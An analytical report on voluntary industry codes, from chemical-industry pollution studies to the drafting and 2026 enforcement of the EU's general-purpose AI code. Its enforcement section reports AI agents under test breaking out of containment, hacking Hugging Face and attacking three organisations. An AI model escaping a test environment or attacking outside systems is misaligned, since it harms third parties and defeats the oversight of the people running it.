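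In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox compared members with the rest of the industry, using government records from 1987 to 1996 for 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each plant's emissions with what they would expect for its size and branch of the industry.

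The firms that joined were larger and better known than those that didn't, and they polluted more than other firms of their size and type, as in the second example above. After 1990, members improved more slowly than non-members. The gap was small, at 0.045 a year on a scale where firms typically differed by 0.8, but it would rarely arise by chance. In the fixed-effects version, the gap was larger but too uncertain to rule out chance. King and Lenox therefore hesitate to say that the code did harm, but they are more confident that it did not help.

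A second comparison included the years before the code. Once King and Lenox had adjusted for size and other differences, non-members' yearly reduction in toxic emissions was about 11 percentage points greater after 1990 than before, while members' was only about 2 points greater. Perhaps the code drew the attention of campaigners and regulators to the companies outside it. If so, it helped reduce non-members' emissions, which would make it look less effective when members are compared with non-members. It's also possible that members reported their emissions more fully.

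The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the ten years. Members could truthfully have advertised large reductions, and the public would have had no way of knowing that other companies had also cut their emissions.

### A stronger method and a worse result

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, studied 3,278 plants and 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001, using instrumental variables to account for self-selection. They estimate that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with a statistically equivalent plant outside the code. Pollution from all plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase was equal to roughly four years of that decline.

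One instrument was whether the firm belonged to the association before the code existed. Others described the firm's other plants. If Dow Chemical has to clean up a plant in New Jersey because of local pressure, joining the code becomes cheaper for the whole company, but a Dow plant in Louisiana has no new reason to pollute less. The comparison then relies on plants like the one in Louisiana, whose owner joined for reasons unrelated to those plants. This assumes that Dow doesn't learn anything in New Jersey that makes the Louisiana plant easier to clean up.

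The 15.9% figure should probably not be taken too literally. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an earlier draft with fewer plants, estimated the effect on pollution per employee at between a 2% fall and a 12% rise, a range that includes no effect. The only finding common to the draft and the published version is that there was no worthwhile reduction. If pollution did rise, one explanation is that companies that could point to the code came under less outside pressure and so made less effort to reduce it.

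The exception is a study of accidents, *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), which covered the same years and a similar set of plants. It estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 69.3%. When Finger and Gamper-Rabindran matched members with non-members that looked similar, the estimate was 0.66 per 100, less than a quarter as large.

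The instrument here, pressure on firms to reduce pollution, is more doubtful. Such pressure may well lead a firm to modernise its equipment, which could prevent accidents with or without a code. The estimated reduction in accidents involving process safety or breaches of the code was 5.75 per 100 plants, which is larger than the estimated reduction in accidents of all kinds. Unless other accidents became more common, at least one of these estimates must be far from the true figure. Still, both methods suggest a benefit from the code.

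If the benefit is real, it supports the idea that companies follow guidelines when they share the danger. An explosion can kill a company's own workers and destroy its own plant, so managers have good reasons to follow advice on preventing one. They can more easily ignore advice on reducing steady pollution, because most of the harm falls on other people. Members may have used the code's information where it served their interests and otherwise used the code to look responsible.

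### Sending in the auditors

The early findings had some influence on the code. When The Duke Chronicle reported the research in *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Responsible Care's spokesman replied that it had already replaced its old codes with a modern management system and added a security programme with outside verification. King writes in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that a federal report credited his and Lenox's research with directly helping to improve the programme. From 2005, independent firms had to audit members' headquarters and plants, and every member had to complete an audit by the end of 2007.

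The introduction of compulsory third-party certification was close to an experiment on whether companies follow a code better when outsiders can check their compliance. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. They compared the change in members' emissions after certification became compulsory with the change at plants outside the code over the same years, so that a new law or a recession affecting both groups would cancel out. On average, certification had no detectable effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, made the same kind of comparison for 1,136 plants and found no significant effect on the number or severity of accidents. Both studies could have missed small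 benefits, but the large improvement that the reformers hoped for is unlikely.

The most likely reason is that companies could pass the audits without cutting emissions. According to a 2013 draft of the emissions study, by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, companies had to show that they had a system for setting and reviewing environmental goals, but they didn't have to reach any particular level of emissions. By 2002, the code also added much less to existing law, which covered 75% of the activities the code required, up from 13% in 1988.

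Audits of management systems have sometimes looked more useful. The new certificate was modelled on ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. In two careful studies, plants certified under ISO 14001 cut their pollution more than others did, though a third study found no link between certification and lower emissions. One possible explanation for the better results is that companies usually choose to seek ISO 14001, whereas Responsible Care required audits of every member. The results may therefore partly reflect which companies volunteered, although those studies tried to allow for this.

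The association now reports that nearly 1,200 plants undergo outside audits. According to the American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers 2024* (2024), members have cut their sulphur oxide emissions by 45% since 2017, while their emissions of hazardous air pollutants have risen by 2%, with 14% more plants reporting them. Neither figure shows how much of the change is due to the code, because there are no figures for similar companies outside it.

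### Early and late joiners

The best direct evidence on timing comes from the US electricity industry. In 1994 the Department of Energy and the power companies' trade associations agreed on a voluntary programme called Climate Challenge. Each participating utility set its own target for reducing greenhouse gas emissions by 2000. The industry hoped to avoid regulation, and the department said that an effective voluntary effort might make regulation unnecessary. Utilities had to report their progress every year, but they faced no penalty for missing their targets and could leave at any time.

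*Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality* (Delmas and Montes-Sancho, 2009) covers 132 large utilities, including some that never joined the programme. Delmas and Montes-Sancho class the utilities that signed at an official ceremony in March 1995 as early joiners. These companies had spent more than a year negotiating the rules with the department, so for them the programme was fairly close to co-design, whereas late joiners signed a text that others had written.

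Early joiners reduced their carbon dioxide emissions per unit of electricity significantly more than utilities that stayed out, but late joiners did not, and neither did participants as a whole. Only 18 of the programme's 124 agreements came after the ceremony. If early joiners were also a large majority of the participants in the study, a big effect among them should have shown up in the result for all participants, so the effect was probably modest.

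The early joiners helped to write the rules, but they may have kept them for other reasons. They came from states with more pressure for environmental laws, depended more on regulators, had closer links with the trade association and had already spent more on controlling air pollution. They also expected that recorded reductions might earn them credit under a future law. Delmas and Montes-Sancho correct for some of these differences with a two-stage model, which first predicts which utilities would join early, late or never, and then compares emissions. The model can't separate the effect of joining early from that of helping to write the rules, because the same companies did both.

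The late joiners are easier to understand. Nine months after the ceremony, a campaign group listed the utility Virginia Power among the worst polluters, partly because it had not joined. The following year the department announced that participants had promised reductions of 44 million tonnes of carbon. A company that signed after that got off the blacklist and could assume that nobody would notice if it contributed nothing. The pressure to sign had brought in more companies without putting more pressure on them to reduce emissions.

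This suggests that a forum should watch later signatories more closely than founders, who may already have reasons to comply. It is weaker evidence about the timing condition, which concerns convening early in the life of a *technology*, because the utilities had been burning coal for decades and even early joiners already had their power stations and habits in place.

### Inspectors, campaigners and the threat of law

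Studies that pool many codes have found similar results. Darnall and Sides (2008), in *Assessing the Performance of Voluntary Environmental Programs*, combined earlier evaluations and found that participants did not, on average, improve more than non-participants. *When Are Voluntary Environmental Programs More Effective?* (2024), a much larger analysis of 103 studies of 23 programmes, is more encouraging. It finds that programmes with more rigorous internal rules improved their members' environmental performance more. But pooling studies doesn't remove their flaws, and strict programmes may also deter companies that don't intend to improve, so the difference may partly reflect which companies joined.

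Government oversight can affect whether companies keep voluntary commitments. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, followed American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003, some of which had promised to police themselves. Plants were more likely to keep the promise if government inspectors watched them and their competitors closely, and if they had made it without an explicit threat of sanctions. Plants with bad records were less likely to keep it. Regular inspection therefore seems to help, while threats may lead reluctant companies to sign codes they don't follow.

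Some governments instead offer less inspection as a reward for joining. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) mention Mexico's Clean Industry Program, which lets certified companies delay inspections and possible fines. This should attract members, but if Short and Toffel are right, it also removes some of the pressure on them to comply.

King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the nuclear industry's own safety institute, which the political scientist Joseph Rees judged highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. The institute twice gave the government regulator its private assessment of a member. The regulator then did its own inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown. *Policing pollution*, an Australian Institute of Criminology study of Responsible Care, likewise argues that most firms may comply voluntarily only if somebody can coerce the few that free ride. This fits the experiments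 in which people contributed more when others could punish them.

King thinks campaign groups can also supply the coercion. The largest review of bodies that give such groups a formal seat gives less reason for hope. *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020), by the non-profit MSI Integrity, examined 40 international initiatives in which companies and civil society groups, sometimes with governments, set standards for corporate conduct. It covered their governance, the scope of their standards, their monitoring of companies and their handling of complaints. It concluded that the initiatives were useful for building trust and sharing experience, but not for holding companies to account or obtaining redress for people whose rights the companies had violated. Civil society groups sat on the boards, but companies kept most of the power, and affected workers and communities rarely had a seat. Monitoring was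 often too weak to find abuses.

The review supports the suspicion that groups can take part in an initiative without having authority over its decisions. It is weaker evidence of results than the pollution studies, because it doesn't compare member companies with similar non-members. It also judges the initiatives as substitutes for enforceable law. Where a government enforces very little, the realistic alternative may have been no check at all, so even a weak initiative could have been an improvement.

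### From pollution to a technology race

Chemical companies compete hard, but one that spends a year installing filters doesn't lose its market for good. A developer in a technology race might, so it should be more tempted to sign a code and do nothing. If a code that was easy to follow failed without penalties in the chemical industry, one that is harder to follow is unlikely to do better among developers who think the first to finish will get most of the rewards. The nuclear institute is a weak counterexample because, as King and Lenox point out, regulation had reduced competition between its members.

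Other differences make compliance look more likely in a technology race. Responsible Care had well over a hundred member firms, so a small one could reasonably expect to escape scrutiny. A race may have only a handful of leading developers, all well known, so each has more to lose from a scandal and would find it harder to hide among the others. If a failure would harm the developer itself, the accident results may be a better guide than the pollution results. That depends on developers believing the danger is real, which was easy for chemical companies after Bhopal.

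The chemical industry created Responsible Care in response to a threat to its reputation. King and Lenox observe that fishermen who overfish lose their own catch, whereas a chemical company suffers from pollution mainly if the public finds out and objects. Its trade association can therefore protect members by improving public opinion instead of reducing pollution. A young technology industry worried about regulation has the same choice.

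Researchers could test the chemical industry's claims only because the law required thousands of plants, including those outside the code, to publish their emissions every year. King and Lenox note that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. A forum that wants to know whether its guideline works would have to ask for comparable figures from the start. It would also need figures from developers who refuse to sign, which would probably require a law. Even with all these figures, five or six developers are too few for this kind of statistical analysis.

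## How the European code for general-purpose AI was drafted

The European Union published its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice on 10 July 2025. The code is voluntary, like Responsible Care, but a law supports it and the companies it applies to did not write it. It covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task and are built into products such as chatbots by other companies. The European Commission, the EU's executive, published three drafts before the final version, so outsiders can follow the drafting in more detail than for most codes.

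### The task set by the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, places duties on any developer that puts a general-purpose model on the European market. Under Article 53, developers must document the model, give information to companies that build on it, have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Article 55 also requires developers of models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable or most widely used ones, to test the models, reduce the risks, keep the models secure and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

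The Act doesn't specify what counts as an adequate test. European standards bodies would normally settle such questions, but that can take years, according to the policy brief *From Code to Compliance* (Soder and Prović, 2025). Under Article 56, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, therefore had to get a code written first.

The article, reprinted in MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet*, gave groups different roles. The AI Office could invite developers and national authorities "to participate in the drawing-up" of the code, while civil society groups, academics and others "may support the process". The code was due by 2 May 2025, three months before the duties began to apply. If it was not finished by August, or was inadequate, the Commission could impose common rules. Failed talks could therefore have left companies with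 rules over which they had less influence, whereas companies can carry on as before when talks on a purely voluntary code fail.

### A thousand participants and thirteen drafters

The European AI Office published its *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024) in July 2024. The call was open to developers that operated in the EU or planned to, companies that build on their models, other industry groups, civil society, copyright holders and academics. A public consultation ran at the same time and received almost 430 submissions. Nearly 1,000 people attended the first plenary on 30 September, according to the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). Few companies build general-purpose models, so their staff were probably a small minority of attendees. CADE's *EU GPAI Code of Practice drafting sparks disagreements* reports that the Commission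 revealed disagreements between developers and other participants at that meeting, before anyone had seen a draft.

The participants joined one or more of four working groups, which dealt with:

- transparency and copyright;
- identifying and assessing systemic risks;
- technical measures to reduce those risks;
- risk management within companies.

The AI Office appointed independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs, and Soder and Prović count 13 of them. The chairs, rather than any of the groups, wrote the first draft using the consultation responses and revised it after each round of comments.

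According to MediaLaws, participants could answer online polls during a working group's video meeting, ask to speak, send in written questions or fill in a questionnaire afterwards. Each group had about 300 members, but only ten preselected people could speak at each meeting. The questionnaire gave the others more room to comment. The European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024) reports 354 written submissions on the first draft.

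The second draft came out only five weeks after the first. In that time the 13 drafters had to read an average of 27 submissions each, run meetings and rewrite the text. They were supposed to reflect the submissions as far as possible while implementing the law convincingly. This gave them wide discretion, because they had to decide what to write when submissions contradicted each other.

The process therefore involved many stakeholders, but most of them commented on a text that others controlled, much as in an ordinary consultation, rather than helping to design it. Unusually, the drafters were experts rather than officials or companies. Scientists also wrote the Asilomar guidelines, but those were rules for their own profession rather than for companies.

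### Separate meetings for developers

Developers also had their own workshops with the chairs. The AI Office justified this by calling developers the "main addressees" of the code. The first workshop took place on 23 October 2024, three weeks before the first draft appeared. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists a fourth round for the last week of March 2025. The workshops followed the Chatham House rule, under which participants may repeat what others said but not reveal who said it. The European Commission promised to give the other participants in the drafting "high-level" minutes.

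It makes sense to talk to developers separately, because they know which tests are feasible and may not discuss their security problems in front of a thousand people, some of whom work for rivals. But if a company claims in private that a measure is impossible, a critic who sees only a summary will find it hard to prove otherwise. The timing also favoured developers. According to MediaLaws, the drafters paused after heavy criticism of the third draft, and there were further consultations with developers before the final text.

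National governments had their own access to the drafting process through the AI Board, which represents the 27 member states. The chairs also presented their work to members of the European Parliament.

No participant had a formal veto. The AI Office and the AI Board decided whether the finished code was adequate, so the drafters had to satisfy them. Developers had a weaker kind of veto, because each could refuse to sign.

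The drafters can ask for more than the legal minimum only as long as the extra measures cost developers less than proving compliance without the code. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that following the code costs a developer €2 million a year more than it thinks the Act requires, while proving compliance without the code costs €3 million a year in lawyers' fees and in answering extra questions from the AI Office. The developer signs, because that is €1 million cheaper. If the drafters then add measures costing another €2 million, it refuses. The Commission can raise the extra cost developers will accept by checking non-signatories more strictly.

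### What changed between the drafts

The first draft appeared on 14 November 2024, the second on 19 December and the third on 11 March 2025. The final text missed the legal deadline by nearly ten weeks and came out about three weeks before the duties began to apply. The third draft had 18 commitments, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025), and the final code has 12. Drafters can merge commitments without dropping anything, so the lower number alone doesn't show that the code got weaker. Changes to particular provisions are better evidence of whether it did.

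The final code has no key performance indicators, which are figures that show whether a company is meeting a commitment, such as the share of serious incidents it reports within a week. Article 56 calls for indicators "as appropriate", and the second draft included some preliminary examples. In its opinion of 1 August 2025, the Commission accepted the omission because the code was new and the signatories varied so much in capacity, but it encouraged them to develop indicators later. Without indicators, the code lacks the kind of comparable figures that allowed researchers to discover that Responsible Care wasn't reducing pollution.

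Whistleblower protections also became weaker. Earlier drafts had provisions for employees who report wrongdoing, but the final text only refers to an existing EU directive. Soder and Prović think the directive probably wouldn't protect staff outside the EU, including in the United States, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do much of their work. The AI Office has since opened a confidential whistleblower tool, as Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports. An engineer in California can use it to send a warning, but confidentiality won't help much if the employer works out who sent it.

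The final code kept external evaluation, in which outside experts test a model, but Soder and Prović note that it requires this only "under specific circumstances", so much depends on how strictly the AI Office interprets them. The AI Office's public position is fairly strict. In *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), the Portuguese news site ECO quotes Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, as saying that a developer with a very capable model has to use external experts to test it.

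The call asked the second working group to work out the details of a list of systemic risks "based on a proposal by the AI Office", so participants were amending the Commission's list rather than making their own. When enforcement began, the Commission named five kinds of large-scale harm that developers of the most advanced models must address, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026): chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and threats to fundamental rights.

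### Complaints about the process

MediaLaws gives the fullest version of the civil society complaint. It objects that the hundreds of people who joined working groups could not take part in the writing, that developers had workshops and others did not, and that the schedule suited organisations with plenty of staff. It also questions why some chairs were neither EU citizens nor affiliated with EU institutions.

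The complaint about the schedule is easy to support. Participants had 27 days to comment on the second draft, over Christmas and New Year, and 19 days for the third. A large company can assign several lawyers to a draft for three weeks, but a small charity may have only one person to review it alongside other work. The complaint about foreign chairs is weaker, because experts on frontier models are scarce and European institutions still had to approve the result.

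The chairs and the Commission dealt with some of these objections during the drafting. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) came with a website, answers to common questions and an explanation of parts of the code, which would have helped people with little time. The chairs also planned extra workshops for civil society groups and for companies that build on the models. But MediaLaws maintains that only developers had workshops, so either the extra ones did not take place or its author did not count them. The Commission's opinion on the final code concluded that the text took due account of the people affected. MediaLaws replies that this does not answer the complaint, which was about how the chairs wrote the text.

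The code's copyright chapter contains five measures. Among other things, developers commit not to collect training data from known piracy websites and to respect machine-readable requests not to copy a site. Following the chapter shows that a developer has met the Act's requirement to have a copyright policy, but not that it used its training data lawfully, which is still for the courts to decide. The chapter therefore offers only modest help to authors who believe that a company has already trained a model on their books.

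Developers complained that the code was too strict. Meta, which owns Facebook and develops AI models, said that it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The chairs had made some concessions to companies. They had adjusted the second draft to take more account of a developer's size, and said that clear commitments had to leave room for the technology to change. One side thought the code too weak and the other too strict, but both had reason to exaggerate, so their disagreement isn't evidence that the drafters found the right balance.

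### What developers do when they consult

People who build AI products would recognise some of the critics' complaints. Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025) compared official advice on consulting outsiders with what practitioners said they did in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*. They analysed 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, none of them companies, then surveyed 130 people who worked on AI systems and interviewed ten.

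The guidance recommends consultation largely as a way to share power. Of the 29 organisations, 26 said it should rebalance who makes decisions, and 22 said it would help anticipate risks. Practitioners mostly consulted people to improve their products. When asked why they did so, 58% chose understanding people's needs and 48% chose making the system easier to use, while only 11% chose giving a say to the people affected.

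| Group | Practitioners who said the system affected this group | Practitioners who involved it |
|---|---|---|
| People affected by the system who don't use it | 32% | 11% |
| The general public | 28% | 4% |

Practitioners were not significantly more likely to involve a group if they expected the system to affect it. Consultation also tended to come late, often once there was a prototype to test. None of the ten interviewees had worked with users or other affected people to decide what the system was for. Management usually set the aim, and outsiders could then suggest improvements to details such as the interface. The European code had a similar limitation, because the Act had already fixed the duties and participants discussed how to carry them out.

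Most of the survey's participants came from Prolific, the recruitment website also used in the race experiment. The sample was not representative of the industry, and the study did not focus on frontier developers, so the percentages may not reflect what happens at OpenAI or Google. The interviewees were also unusually interested in consultation, so practice elsewhere may well be worse.

Kallina and colleagues report that only 28% of the practitioners said they consulted people to meet legal requirements, but those who did ranked this among their most important reasons, which is more encouraging for a code with legal force. They also report that 80% of the interviewees saw a possible conflict between what consultation might reveal and their employer's commercial interests. A specific legal duty will probably do more than general advice to make developers listen to outsiders when doing so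 is expensive.

### Who signed, and what they got for it

In September 2026 the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies and organisations that had signed the whole code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral. Elon Musk's company xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must show in another way that it meets the rules on transparency and copyright. Meta, which had refused to sign in July 2025, was still not on the list, and neither were leading Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba.

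The number of signatures is a poor measure of how well the code covers the most dangerous models. The safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, and the drafters expected it to cover 5 to 15 developers at any time. Some signatories, such as the Italian telecoms company Fastweb, are probably not among them. Most of the American companies that build the most capable models have signed.

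Meta signed a separate European code on labelling AI-generated content, so its refusal to sign the general-purpose code was not an objection to European codes in general. A Meta executive explains the decision to sign in *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Reinisch, 2026). More than 180 organisations have signed the labelling code. Labelling probably costs Meta less than the duties in the general-purpose code would, and the company already had a labelling programme.

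Signing gives a developer an accepted way to show that it obeys the Act. The Commission also promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. In its call, the AI Office said only that developers could "rely on" the code to demonstrate compliance, and it reserved a legal presumption of compliance for companies that follow a formal European standard. MediaLaws, however, says that signing the code brings a "presumption of compliance". The difference could matter in a dispute, because a company with a legal presumption in its favour does not have to prove its case from the beginning.

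Meta refused to sign the code, but it still has to obey the Act that the code interprets. Any developer that doesn't sign has to prove its compliance by other means, and the Commission has announced stricter checks on such companies, according to *AI Act*, an explanation by the French law firm UGGC Avocats.

Signatories can also influence how the code works in practice through a taskforce they have set up, chaired by the AI Office, to apply it consistently. Some of the wording still needed explaining after a year. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) covers only the commitment on who within a company is responsible for managing systemic risk. It identifies the clause dividing up these responsibilities as the one that most needs clarification, and offers companies a checklist. Developers therefore signed before they knew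 exactly what some of the promises meant, and taskforce meetings may now matter as much as the original drafting. Civil society groups had a formal role in the drafting but are not signatories.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties applied for a year before the Commission could enforce them. On 2 August 2026 the AI Office gained the power to demand documents, test models itself, order corrections and impose fines. Just before this date, OpenAI set out how its practices matched the code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*). The timing suggests that the company took the deadline seriously, but it doesn't suggest that the company changed its practices.

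The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August, both to companies that had signed the code and to companies that had not. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One went to developers of advanced models and covered security, external evaluation and how they monitored models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. Chinese companies were also questioned, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

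Until then, supervision had been "very cooperative", according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers. A harder case had already arisen in July. OpenAI revealed that its AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had broken out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its models had attacked three organisations during testing. Both companies had signed the full code. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) described the Commission's response as the first test of enforcement.

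On 6 November the Commission sent both companies more questions, including how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. Virkkunen told journalists that the companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. Developers can't report incidents they haven't noticed, and Virkkunen said the companies sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing.

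It is also unclear whether the Act covers what happened. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development and prototyping before release, and the agents were still being tested. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about how far the Act reaches. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources who said the Commission planned formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. These sources thought the incidents might count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Commission said it had only asked for information and was assessing the replies.

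### The code and the five conditions

The code does best on coverage. Meta and the Chinese developers have not signed it, but the Act still applies to them if they sell a general-purpose model in Europe, as it does to everyone else. A developer can avoid the Act by staying out of the European market, although for most large companies this would mean giving up a lot of revenue. The Act may also not cover a laboratory that races in private and releases nothing.

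The code's timing had mixed effects. Legislators added the rules on general-purpose AI "at the last minute", according to MediaLaws, after the technology had become popular in 2022. By the time drafting began, the leading developers had customers, investors, products on sale and established habits. Some of those habits helped. Soder and Prović point out that the safety framework the code requires resembles the policies that OpenAI and Anthropic had already written for themselves. This probably made the code easier to sign, but it also means the code adds less. Its clearest additional effects are likely to come from details such as fixed timetables and reports to a regulator.

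The code could do little about whether developers shared the danger. Some of the risks on the Commission's list, such as loss of control, could eventually harm them too. But in the incidents of 2026 the direct victims were other organisations, and the companies responsible mainly faced embarrassment and questions from regulators. The incidents gave developers and officials evidence that nobody had when the experts were writing the code. That is a reason to review it, and Article 56 directs the AI Office to encourage such reviews.

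The regulator, at least, can now observe more of what developers do, because the AI Office receives safety frameworks, reports on individual models and notices of serious incidents. But a developer can submit its report on a new model when it releases the model or shortly afterwards, which by Fudenberg and Koh's reasoning may be too late to keep rivals pacing. Much of the information also comes from the developers. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises an open letter from November in which campaigners and researchers complain that the most demanding duties rest on "self-declarations". They want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results for itself.

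The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual sales for a breach. For a company with sales of €20 billion, that is €600 million, far more than the grant that Martin Cline lost. But it is only about eleven days' revenue, and a developer that expects to gain more than that by releasing a model before its rivals could pay the fine and still profit. The chance of avoiding a fine altogether makes the risk more tempting. In extreme cases, the Commission can also have a model taken off the market, which would reduce the gain from releasing early much more than a fine would.

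By early December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had faced only questions about the incidents. The Commission may also hesitate for political reasons, since President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies. If it does go ahead, a ruling that the Act covers tests inside a company could matter more than the size of the fine, because so much of the competition between developers takes place before release.

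## Voluntary AI forums from 2016 to 2026

The forums in this section have no legal force, so a developer that breaks a commitment made there risks little more than harm to its reputation and governments losing patience with it. A developer that breaks the European code, by contrast, may have to answer to a regulator. The table compares six forums, one of which still seemed to be only a plan in early December 2026.

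| Forum | Convener | In the room | Who wrote the text | Decision rule | Product | Absent competitors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partnership on AI (2016) | Large US technology companies | Companies, charities, universities, media | Staff and working groups | Board of company and outside members | Guidance | Most Chinese developers |
| Asilomar AI Principles (2017) | Future of Life Institute | More than 100 researchers, executives and scholars | Organisers, using participants' comments | 90% of participants | 23 principles | Nearly all Chinese developers |
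| Frontier Model Forum (2023) | Four developers | Member companies | Staff and members | Agreement among members | Technical reports, information sharing | At launch, Meta, Amazon, xAI and Chinese developers |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) | Google, OpenAI, Anthropic | A working group | Not settled | Not settled | Standards for tests, incident reports and auditors | At first, Meta and many open-model developers |
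| White House Accord (September 2026) | President Trump | Officials and executives | Unclear | Each company signs or refuses | One page on controls and audits | Microsoft, Amazon, Chinese developers |
| Paris Call (November 2026) | President Macron | About 50 leaders, executives and researchers | Unclear | Each party signs or refuses | A declaration | Google, Meta, xAI, Chinese developers |

Only the Paris Call clearly included scientists, officials and companies. But participants in a 2017 meeting, which hardly any officials attended, probably had more say over the wording.

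### The older forums

In January 2017, the Future of Life Institute brought AI researchers, executives and scholars from other fields to Asilomar, where the recombinant DNA conference had met in 1975. The organisers had collected ideas from earlier reports on AI and asked participants to comment on a draft list of principles before they arrived. Small groups then discussed and reworded them. The organisers kept the 23 principles that at least 90% of participants supported in a final survey.

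Under this rule, any 11 people in a group of 100 could block a principle. At least 11 would almost certainly have objected to a principle that named a particular test or deadline, so it isn't surprising that the ones that passed are general. At the 2025 biotechnology summit, by contrast, about a tenth of the participants could publish a statement. Under one of the 23 AI principles, teams developing AI should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. This addresses race dynamics but doesn't specify what any team should do. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Elon Musk both endorsed the principles and later ran competing developers. Nobody can say whether they followed this one, because it is hard to think of conduct that would clearly violate it.

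Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft were among the founders of the Partnership on AI in 2016. Dozens of charities, universities and media organisations later joined, and the partnership has published guidance on subjects such as synthetic media and the release of large models. Access Now, a digital rights group, resigned in 2020, saying it had not found that the partnership changed its member companies' attitudes. As a departing member, Access Now had some reason to stress its disappointment, and it couldn't know how the companies would have behaved without the partnership, but it had seen the discussions from the inside. Baidu, the first Chinese member, also left in 2020.

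Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, days after making voluntary commitments at the White House. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Only companies can be members, so Raymond and DeNardis would class it as self-regulation. In 2025 the members agreed to share information about threats, weaknesses in their models and worrying new capabilities. Rivals were therefore already exchanging safety information before the 2026 argument about whether the law allows it.

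### Why the rivals began to talk in 2026

In July 2026 Hassabis, now the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body for frontier AI. An open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, discussed how fast developers should go. The same month, AI agents being tested broke into Hugging Face.

When Amodei published his essay on 12 September calling for a slowdown, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already been discussing a joint standards body, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI publicly confirmed the work three days later (The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026)). Its chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the three companies had been cooperating on safety for several weeks, which puts the start in roughly August.

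These dates suggest that the breach brought the rivals together, but they don't prove it, since Hassabis made his proposal in the same month and people had suggested similar bodies for years. If the breach was the trigger, the companies convened as Collingridge would have predicted, because they had seen a harm, and at a time when each had a great deal to lose by slowing down.

Amodei warned of a larger danger, that AI agents might be able to shut down the internet in as little as six months. He wanted developers to coordinate on testing, auditing and speed. His request to coordinate on speed started the legal dispute described below.

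### A standards body without a regulator

On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies intended to proceed without government oversight and hoped to launch the group by early 2027. The group's provisional name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that its rules would cover pre-release tests, incident reports and the qualifications of outside auditors. A news aggregator has since reported that the group has launched, but the companies do not appear to have confirmed this.

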